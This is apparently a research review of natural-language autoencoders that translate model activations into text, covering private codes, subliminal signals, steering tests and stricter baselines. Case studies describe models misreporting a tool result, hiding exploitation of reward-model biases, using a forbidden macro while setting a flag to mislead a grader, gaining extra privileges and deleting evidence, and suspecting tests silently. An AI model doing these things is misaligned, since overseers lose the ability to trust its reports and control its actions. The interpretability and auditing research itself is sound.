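Dingeto looked for fluent codes in a setting where the truth of every claim is known exactly. Each story fills five slots in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A second set of stories describes a customer at a market. The target models were small transformers trained only on these stories. For both sets of stories, Dingeto recorded the activation after the first three details appeared and before the last two.

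Dingeto first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on correct descriptions of whole stories. Training then alternated between fitting the reconstructor and rejection sampling, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations and trains on those that reconstruct best. Dingeto ran this five times, three on the first kind of story and two on the second. The average scores were between 0.71 and 0.86, and all five pairs developed codes. In the coded slots, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

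To check that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced each reconstructor with one that had never received the pair's explanations. The original reconstructors had relied on the words in coded slots in 53 to 89% of cases. The new ones did so in only 8 to 23%, but they still relied on the true claims. A weaker reconstructor would have relied less on the true claims as well. Another set of independent reconstructors, trained on differently worded templates, gave nearly the same results, so unfamiliar phrasing was not the cause.

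The unavailability of the truth does not fully explain why the pairs used codes. In the market stories, a probe could read some details from the activation 55 to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. One code even used a slot for something that had not yet happened when Dingeto recorded the activation.

Dingeto also trained an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words the NLA stated, but only 6% were true. This resembles the pattern in the synthetic runs, but Dingeto measured it with the pair's own reconstructor, so some of the false words may have been hints that an outsider could also use.

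### Why the results differ

The synthetic pairs had a warm start too, so a warm start is not enough to prevent fluent codes. Their warm start may even have made codes easier to form, because the example descriptions included the activity and the ending, which the activation could not contain. The verbalizer therefore learned to fill two slots with nothing to base them on. In the first kind of story, each slot has eight possible words, so the two together have 64 combinations and can carry 6 bits. Identifying one of 12 places takes only about 3.6 bits, so the pair could have encoded the place in the activity and the ending while naming a wrong place.

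Anthropic's method also has the KL penalty, which Dingeto does not list among the training steps for the synthetic pairs. Scale may also matter, because the synthetic verbalizer and reconstructor had half a billion parameters, while Anthropic's started as copies of much larger models, whose ordinary use of English would be harder to train away. A synthetic explanation also has only five words that vary, so each can have a large effect on the reconstruction. In the released Qwen NLA, changing a single claim rarely makes much difference to the reconstruction, so any one word could carry little of a code, although a code spread over many words is still possible. Dingeto did not test these differences one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

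The results also come from different tests, because Dingeto used the independent reconstructors only in the synthetic setting. The released NLAs passed a paraphrase test, which a synthetic NLA full of codes could also pass. For example, a paraphrase of the explanation about Mia might put her "in the marketplace, holding a mirror". It would keep the false place and the false object, so the original reconstructor would probably still recover the activation. The results on released NLAs make a large code in their exact wording unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about codes in the content of their claims.

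In Lek and colleagues' experiment, an outside reader could use the explanations to tell similar texts apart, so at least some of the specific information in them is available to readers other than the reconstructor. But the reconstructor might be getting more information from the same explanations than the outside reader did.

### Signals that survive rewording

Suppose a verbalizer mentions a king whenever an activation encodes the model's suspicion that it is being tested. This signal would survive a faithful paraphrase or a French translation, because both would still mention the king. The king could be a false detail or, like Mike's hat, a true but unimportant part of the text. Either way, the verbalizer conveys the hidden information through which details it mentions. The more false details an NLA produces, the more ways it has to do this, and an NLA that learned from deliberately false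 descriptions still reconstructed activations well.

The researchers who trained that NLA suggested a comparison with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that a model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after training on number sequences from an owl-loving copy of itself, even though researchers had filtered out any reference to owls.

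Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A judge model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Training another copy of the model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11, but the effects for three other animals were small or uncertain. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins.

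This shows that text can carry a signal that a check of its meaning won't find. It doesn't show that such a signal survives a paraphrase by a different model, because the biased model wrote the paraphrases. In the tests on NLAs, a separate model rewrites the explanation, which should remove much of the signal if it is in the verbalizer's exact wording, but a signal in the choice of claims would remain.

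NLAs might be prone to subliminal signals. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers see subliminal learning most consistently when both models derive from the same model, as a verbalizer and a reconstructor do. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with paraphrases written by a Llama model with a preference for tigers, and traced it to a single direction in the model's activations. A reconstructor outputs a vector in activation space, so such a signal could affect its output directly.

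However, subliminal learning may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. For example, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without that prompt. The rate before training was 9%. An NLA always uses the same prompts, so this dependence on the prompt may not prevent subliminal learning there.

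An NLA's reconstructor also has a much easier task than the student in these experiments. The student picks up a preference as a side effect of training on something else, while the reconstructor receives the correct activation after every explanation and learns directly from its errors, so it could learn a code in false details without any subliminal effect. It is still a hypothesis that released NLAs contain such a code. Replacing the false details in explanations from the NLA for Qwen3.6-27B made the reconstruction much worse, but the test did not show whether a reader outside the pair could also have used those details.

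## Does the test show what the model does with the information?

An explanation could be free of private codes and correct about everything an activation encodes, and still not show what the model does with that information. An activation encodes a fact if someone can recover the fact from it. The model uses the fact if changing the part of the activation that encodes it would change the output.

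In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes read from a model's activations whether a prompt belongs to a test or to ordinary use. An attack on the prompts' format disrupted the models' behaviour, but a probe trained on the original format still ranked test prompts above ordinary ones at least 98% of the time. The activations therefore still encoded the information after the behaviour stopped reflecting it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, pushing the activations along the direction for "test" changed the results on three tasks, while random directions had no effect. So models can use this information, even if they don't always do so.

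The reconstruction test can't detect this difference because the score depends only on the activation, the explanation and the reconstructor. What the model does with an activation depends on later layers. Suppose two models have identical first 20 layers, but only the first model's later layers respond to signs of a test. Given the same input, both models produce the same activation at layer 20, so with the same reconstructor, any explanation of it gets the same score for both. The explanation "the model is being careful because it suspects a test" could be true of the first model but would be false of the second.

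### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion from the wording of explanations. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterise it by describing what it does. In their example, one clause identifies a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a second characterises it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second clause does not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

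An intervention can test whether a model uses a piece of information. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph, which maps how internal features contribute to one another and to the output, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have had this effect.

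"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each, the two descriptions would get the same score, although only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that this is an idealisation. A real activation contains much more than a Texas direction, so the two phrases wouldn't reconstruct it equally well. They also note that the features in the intervention belong to a substitute network trained to imitate Haiku. The graph therefore describes Haiku only if the substitute is faithful, although "Sacramento" did come from Haiku itself.

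The line between identifying an activation and characterising its role is less clear than these examples suggest, because one statement can do both. If an activation encodes a plan, "the model intends to end the line with 'rabbit'" identifies the activation and also describes its role. Reconstruction can reward this statement because the reconstructor has to recover the plan as part of the activation. But the reward is the same whether or not the model follows the plan.

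### Steering with edited explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested exactly this kind of statement by intervention. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and the model normally completed the second with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors, Δ, to the real activation $h$ at the line break:

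$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or higher, the rhymes with "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried direct patching, which replaces the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This is more demanding because the reconstruction must supply everything else the model needs from that activation, and no α amplifies the edit. Direct patching did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer,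 though the plan may also be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

The word "mouse" appears in the edited explanation, so the added vector might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but it always gave an odd one when the formula was absent. The researchers edited the explanations at the end of the formula to describe even numbers as penalised, and averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations. Adding the average at that one token produced more odd answers than adding a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

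The edit changed only the description of the reward, so it seems unlikely to have promoted odd numbers directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captures a belief the model holds before it chooses a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then be causally connected to the answer, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

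*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) applied the method to mathematical reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B often interrupts its solutions with paragraphs that begin with "Wait" and recheck earlier work. NLA explanations at paragraph breaks end with a prediction of the next words, so Vitenko replaced this with a prediction of either doubt or a continued solution. The table shows how often the next paragraph then began with doubt.

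| Added to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the effect their text describes. Vitenko then averaged 35 edits towards continuing, taken from a single solution, and added the average at paragraph breaks in other solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size did not shorten the output. Accuracy fell by 7 points on competition problems.

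These results are better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change in English into a change in activation that the model responds to appropriately. Vitenko did not test whether a hand-written text would have worked as well as the verbalizer's explanation. One explanation also quoted a sentence that the model had never written. Steering can put a model into a state it was not in before, so a successful edit shows how the model responds to the new state and is weaker evidence about what the original state was doing.

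### Case studies with other kinds of evidence

In two of Anthropic's case studies, support for the NLA's explanations came from methods other than reconstruction. In the first, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

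The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore interpret them as evidence that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The attribution graph supports the claim about the early calculation, but it doesn't establish whether that interpretation is right.

The other case is the early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. The team examined five conversations in which it switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian conversation, the user had mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed this to champagne, so the word was not the cause.

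The team later found faulty training data that explains how the model could have acquired the habit. This strongly supports the hypothesis that the explanations suggested. It is less direct evidence about any single activation than the Dallas intervention, because finding the data doesn't show which internal states produced the Russian reply.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but not mentioning the test is weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6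 brought up the subject unprompted less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

A model can also act on such a suspicion without writing it down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. The gap in the use of type hints was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

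Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. One scenario tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair. In one run, it declined, and its reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

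For a systematic measure, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each. A grader model checked whether any of the 50 referred to a test, and a single match was enough to flag the transcript. Nobody can observe directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed three things that ought to affect its suspicion:

1. They compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.
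2. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, using a vector derived from prompts that state that a test is under way. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
3. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were within the noise.

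The percentages are hard to interpret in absolute terms. If each token matched independently with probability $p$, the share of flagged transcripts would be $1-(1-p)^{50}$, so a match rate of only 0.45% per token would flag 20% of transcripts. The team considers the measure useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

On the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. Sampling explains part of the gap. If suspicion appeared in 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it 61% of the time. But the explanations also failed to mention suspicion at tokens right next to where the model had written about it. A transcript without a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

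Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they object that nothing in the study shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

This objection is most convincing for the first and third manipulations, because evaluation prompts differ from ordinary ones in format, and rewriting them for realism makes them less artificial. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, and its vector comes from explicit statements about testing, so benchmark format is a less plausible explanation. But steering shows only that the verbalizer can detect a test-related direction that researchers have added. The same direction may not be present when the model reads an ordinary benchmark question.

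It would also help to know which features of a prompt make a model suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in several open models, the plausibility of the task mattered but the realism of the scenario did not. A rewrite meant to add realism could easily change both.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to obtain a ground truth by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations using activation oracles, ten linear probes and a method that translates activations into likely words, but none of these worked reliably. The study did not test NLAs, so it is unknown whether one would do better.

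### An audit with a planted objective

In the auditing experiment, the researchers knew the right answer because they had trained the behavior into the model themselves. The model was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study. The documents describe 52 preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

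Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate Haiku. The agent succeeded if it found that Haiku knew about the biases of reward models and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in about 12 to 15% of runs, four to five times as often as the baselines. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA explanations that described such behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

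The advantage depended on which documents the agents could search and which layer the NLA was trained on. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, keyword search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs trained on the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. The NLA also did not help agents find significantly more of the preferences themselves.

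Because the objective was real, the explanations that named it were broadly correct about the model. This is stronger evidence than a plausible account of an unknown motive. But the score measures whether an agent finds the right overall cause, so it doesn't show that the state described in a given explanation caused the model to add chocolate to the recipe.

### Intermediate steps in a calculation

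Models can also work through a problem without writing anything down. In 2026, researchers tested whether verbalizers can reveal this reasoning. They gave about 900 competition maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B and told them to answer immediately. They then examined each released NLA's explanation of the last activation before the answer.

Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. Qwen's explanations were of little use. For the other two, these are the shares of explanations that revealed something about the reasoning:

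| | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a connected chain of steps | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

One of the best explanations was for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. It also gave 1.5 as another possible answer.

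Even a good explanation might be a guess, because a verbalizer that recognises the problem and the likely answer could fill in a sensible method itself. That would also explain why reasoning appears more often before correct answers. To test whether the reconstruction score could rule this out, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented explanations reconstructed the activation as well as the verbalizer's explanation did, although a single one usually did worse.

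The NLAs were also too inaccurate to track small differences reliably. When the researchers changed only the price in a problem about cans of soup, the average activation across the variants was a better reconstruction than any of the three NLAs produced. The FVE within this set was therefore below zero, even if it is high on ordinary text.

In one example, steering corrected a wrong answer, but this is little evidence that the explanation had found the mistake. Asked for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n+1$ and $2^n-1$ are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest of these. Removing the mistake from the explanation and steering with the difference produced the correct answer. But when the researchers tried this on 65 problems, edits from the same problem corrected 11 answers and edits from a random other problem corrected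 10. Almost any edit of that size seems to have worked about as well.

### Predicting what would change an answer

An explanation that reveals what a model uses should help a reader predict which changes to the prompt would affect the answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a short function with parameters called "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30.

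The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, some true and some false, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely each was to be true. Every run included the conversation, and some also let Opus request NLA explanations at up to 32 positions at a time. Opus ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4% of the time without the NLA and 80.8% with it. Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The NLA made no difference to GPT-5.5's score and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 79.3% to 65.4%.

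The explanations usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. A judge model looked for explicit statements that one caused the other and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

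Neither longer training nor a better design helped Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This fits their suggestion that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

NLAs still helped in the audit because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, a planted objective often appears in explanations as something foreign to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. An auditor can notice it without knowing how it affects the answer. When the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, it doesn't stand out, and the auditor needs the connection to the answer that the explanation leaves out. Their result doesn't show that the activations lack this connection, and better tools might still find it.

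### Hypotheses and how to check them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses and then confirming them with slower methods, as they do in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that this approach works best where it is least needed. Researchers can check an explanation of a rhyme or a tool call in other ways, but a production model suspected of strategic deception has no planted objective to compare with the explanation, so the hypothesis may remain unconfirmed indefinitely.

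Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the NLAs contributed as a source of hypotheses. They described the behaviour in four of Anthropic's case studies to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every combination of model and case. Researchers who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if good guesses are this easy to get, a tool that can identify the right one is more useful than one that produces more guesses, and the NLA gave no benefit in identifying the right one.

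This criticism applies to behaviour that someone has already noticed. An NLA can also draw attention to a transcript that looks normal. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading.

Some checks are still possible without a ground truth. Researchers can't observe a belief, but they can alter the state that an explanation describes and see whether the behaviour changes. Such an intervention can't easily show whether the description is right. Bazzani and Mossing mention another investigation, in which an early Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a system and then removed the evidence. The removal is visible in the transcript, while the motive, avoiding detection,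 comes from the NLA. If steering against the state the NLA described stopped the model from deleting the evidence, researchers would know that the state mattered. But the same result might occur if the state represented tidying up after a task, and an auditor mainly needs to know which of those two motives the model had.

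## How can the test be made stricter?

Each claim takes work to test by intervention, so researchers have also looked for ways to learn more from the reconstruction test itself. The easiest is to report an explanation's score beside the scores of simpler texts.

### Baselines for the score

An FVE above zero shows only that an explanation beats the overall mean activation. Other comparisons are harder to beat.

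| Baseline | What it means if the explanation scores little better |
|---|---|
| The mean activation of similar inputs | The explanation conveys little beyond the kind of input |
| The last token, or the last few | A short quotation would have done nearly as well |
| A summary by a model that reads the text but not the activation | The verbalizer may have added nothing to what the text shows |
| The explanation of another input | The explanation is generic |

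The first baseline depends on which inputs count as similar. In the test with cans of soup, all three NLAs did worse than the mean over variants of the same problem, but they would easily have beaten a mean over all text.

Bazzani and Mossing report scores of 0.64 from a quotation of the last 12 tokens and about 0.8 from the NLA, so the explanations removed (0.80 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 44%, of the error that the quotation left. A longer quotation can score higher than the NLA. In a quick follow-up to the experiment with deliberately false descriptions, a reconstructor that received the last 64 tokens reached 0.81, while the complete NLAs in the same test ended at 0.67. Explanations can still be more useful than quotations, for instance by naming a writer's native language, but the score doesn't measure this.

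The same experiments provide a rough baseline for outside summaries. At the end of the normal warm start, the reconstructor reached 0.61 from descriptions that Claude had written without access to the activations. The finished NLA reached 0.70, so it removed only about 23% of the remaining error. Even that figure may overstate the NLA's advantage, because its reconstructor had trained for longer. A fair comparison would train a second reconstructor on outside summaries for just as long.

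Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin that supports the same conclusion. One model's reconstructor could still use explanations from another model's verbalizer, but reconstruction quality fell by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the prompt.

For the last baseline, the other input must be chosen carefully. One of Dingeto's controls tested each probe on the activation in the next row of the dataset. It should have scored zero, but it scored 0.163 because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Using activations from half a dataset away brought the score down to chance.

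Similar inputs are a problem for that kind of control, but they make a stricter test of whether an explanation is specific. Lek and colleagues use their pairs of similar texts in this way. They compare the probability $p$ that an outside reader gives to the correct answer $y$ after reading the right explanation $z$, the other text's explanation $z'$, or nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid z')}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y\mid z)}{p(y\mid\varnothing)}}_{\text{help from the right one}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y\mid\varnothing)}{p(y\mid z')}}_{\text{harm from the other}}$$

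During training, the total rose from 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). A reader who starts with even odds on the two answers can gain at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the right explanation. For such a reader, at least 1.7 of the 2.4 nats at the top of the range would come from the harm done by the other explanation. This harm is expected, since an accurate explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book" should lead to the wrong answer about its counterpart, "Alice lent Bob a book". But the total alone doesn't show how much the right explanation helped.

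According to *some observations about nla explanations*, replacing a paragraph with one from a random other explanation consistently hurt reconstruction more than deleting it in tests on the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Comparing an explanation only with one from another input therefore overstates how much the right text contributes, because the wrong text does harm of its own. A stricter test would also include a version with the text removed.

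None of these baselines measures whether an explanation is true, so a stricter test needs to score truth separately from usefulness. Lek and colleagues use one judge model to check the explanation's claims against the source and another to answer questions from the explanation alone. With Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the second judge picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates 98.0% of the time, even though the first judge found no support for most of the claims.

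### Training against rival explanations

Denamganaï proposes evaluating NLAs against rival explanations that differ in a single claim, and adding the same comparison to their training. A typical loss for such a game is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;\gamma-S(c_0)+\max_k S(c_k)\big)\big]$$

where $S(c)$ is the score a listener gives to candidate $c$ after reading the explanation, $c_0$ is the true candidate, and the $c_k$ are its rivals. The loss reaches zero only when the true candidate beats the best rival by the margin γ. If γ is 0.10 and the two score 0.80 and 0.79, the loss is 0.09. Ordinary training on reconstruction has little reason to widen a gap of 0.01 between a true claim and a false one, but this loss puts all the pressure there.

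Nobody has yet tested the proposal on an NLA. Denamganaï suggests starting from the released models, which already showed a weak preference for the original explanation. The choice of rivals would matter a great deal, because the verbalizer writes without access to them and so can learn to include only the kinds of detail on which rivals usually differ.

A harder problem is deciding which candidate is true. Denamganaï's experiment assumed that the verbalizer's own explanation was true. Training on the same assumption would reward the pair for making every claim affect the reconstruction, including false claims, and could strengthen private codes. Someone would have to check the claims before they were used as true candidates, which is feasible for claims about the text but not for claims about what a model intends.

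To test explanations of internal states, Denamganaï suggests creating the state deliberately. Researchers could steer a model towards a particular persona while leaving the conversation unchanged. The steered and unsteered activations would then need different descriptions, and someone who had only the transcript would have to guess. The researchers would need to confirm by another method that the steering worked, for example by judging what the model writes next. They would also need to check that the steered activations still resemble those the verbalizer was trained on.

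Ranking candidates is also easier than accepting or rejecting a single claim. In a test of whether activation oracles could detect flattery, one oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time because nearly all of them were "No", but its probability of "Yes" was higher for a flattering response than for an honest one 83% of the time. A monitor needs one threshold that works across conversations, and Denamganaï suggests setting it so that only 1% of control cases raise a false alarm.

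### Rewarding claims directly

Dingeto tried to train the released Qwen verbalizer to make more grounded claims, once with rejection sampling and once with GRPO, using a reward based on how much each clause affected the reconstruction. Both methods raised the reward, but neither significantly changed the share of grounded claims in the claim-by-claim audit. At a threshold of 0.05, that share was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after rejection sampling and 2.0% after GRPO. The verbalizers had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed the clauses that the reward counted. Even if training had produced more grounded claims, they would not necessarily have been true, because a false claim can also be grounded.

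Selecting the best of several explanations helped only slightly. When an outside judge chose the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. Most of the alternatives were about as unreliable as the original.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success by adding a reward for accuracy. They trained an NLA for 500 steps in the usual way, then for 50 more with the added reward. To set it, Claude Opus 4.8 read the text before the activation and four continuations sampled from the model, then scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. The added reward accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. However, Opus also graded the final claims, so some of the improvement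 may reflect what Opus in particular accepts as accurate.

Using a truth reward throughout training made the explanations vague, even though the judge was instructed to give very little credit to empty statements. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the long-running reward described an academic event, probably at a university, "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but also less informative. Using the reward for just 50 steps raised the vagueness rating only from 3.2 to 3.6.

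The reward also covers only claims that a reader can check against the text and its continuations. Under the instructions, a claim about the model's inner state neither raised nor lowered the reward. Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the source text could make explanations less likely to include information found only in the activation, which is often what an auditor wants.

### Rewarding more of the information

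The test could also require reconstructing more of the target model. Bazzani and Mossing tried five layers instead of one but found no clear benefit.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that it no longer depends only on the mean of the activations that fit an explanation. In their example with the directions up, down, left and right, this lets the word "horizontal" earn a reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

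$$x=a\,h+b\,\varepsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1$$

Here ε is random noise, and $a$ and $b$ set how much of the original remains. Suppose the true direction is right, and the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. The reconstructor can't choose between them from the copy alone, but "horizontal" rules out up. The reward is the negative error in predicting the noise, added up over many noise levels:

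$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon(x,\lambda,z)\|^2\,d\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

The explanation makes no difference when λ is high, because the copy is almost clean. When λ is low, the copy is nearly all noise and the explanation helps only through the mean, as before. The benefit comes from intermediate levels. In the example, the total reward for "horizontal" is about log 2 nats higher than for an uninformative explanation, which matches the one bit the word conveys.

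The researchers trained ordinary NLAs and Flow-NLAs for the same three models. In each cell of the table, the ordinary NLA comes first.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Accuracy on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
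| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained fewer false claims, but most claims still had no support in the text. An unsupported detail can still increase the new reward if it makes the activation easier to predict. Lek and colleagues also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

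### Changing the model being explained

All of these methods leave the target model unchanged. If an activation doesn't contain a detail in a readable form, training the verbalizer better can't supply it, so Dingeto tried training the target model as well.

The obvious method is to pull each activation towards its own reconstruction. Doing this erased readable content at every strength Dingeto tried, while the model's language performance stayed the same. The reconstruction lacks whatever the reader failed to recover, so each pull shrinks that part of the activation. If a pull removed 10% of it, fifty pulls would leave about 0.5%. New probes couldn't detect the lost content, so it hadn't moved to another direction. The reconstruction error would be very low because there was less left to reconstruct.

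Relying on a fixed probe also failed, this time because the model's activations drifted as it continued training. Within 1,500 steps, the old probes were close to chance. A linear map with an offset, fitted without any labels to about 7,000 pairs of old and new activations, fully restored the probes' performance, so the information was still in the activations.

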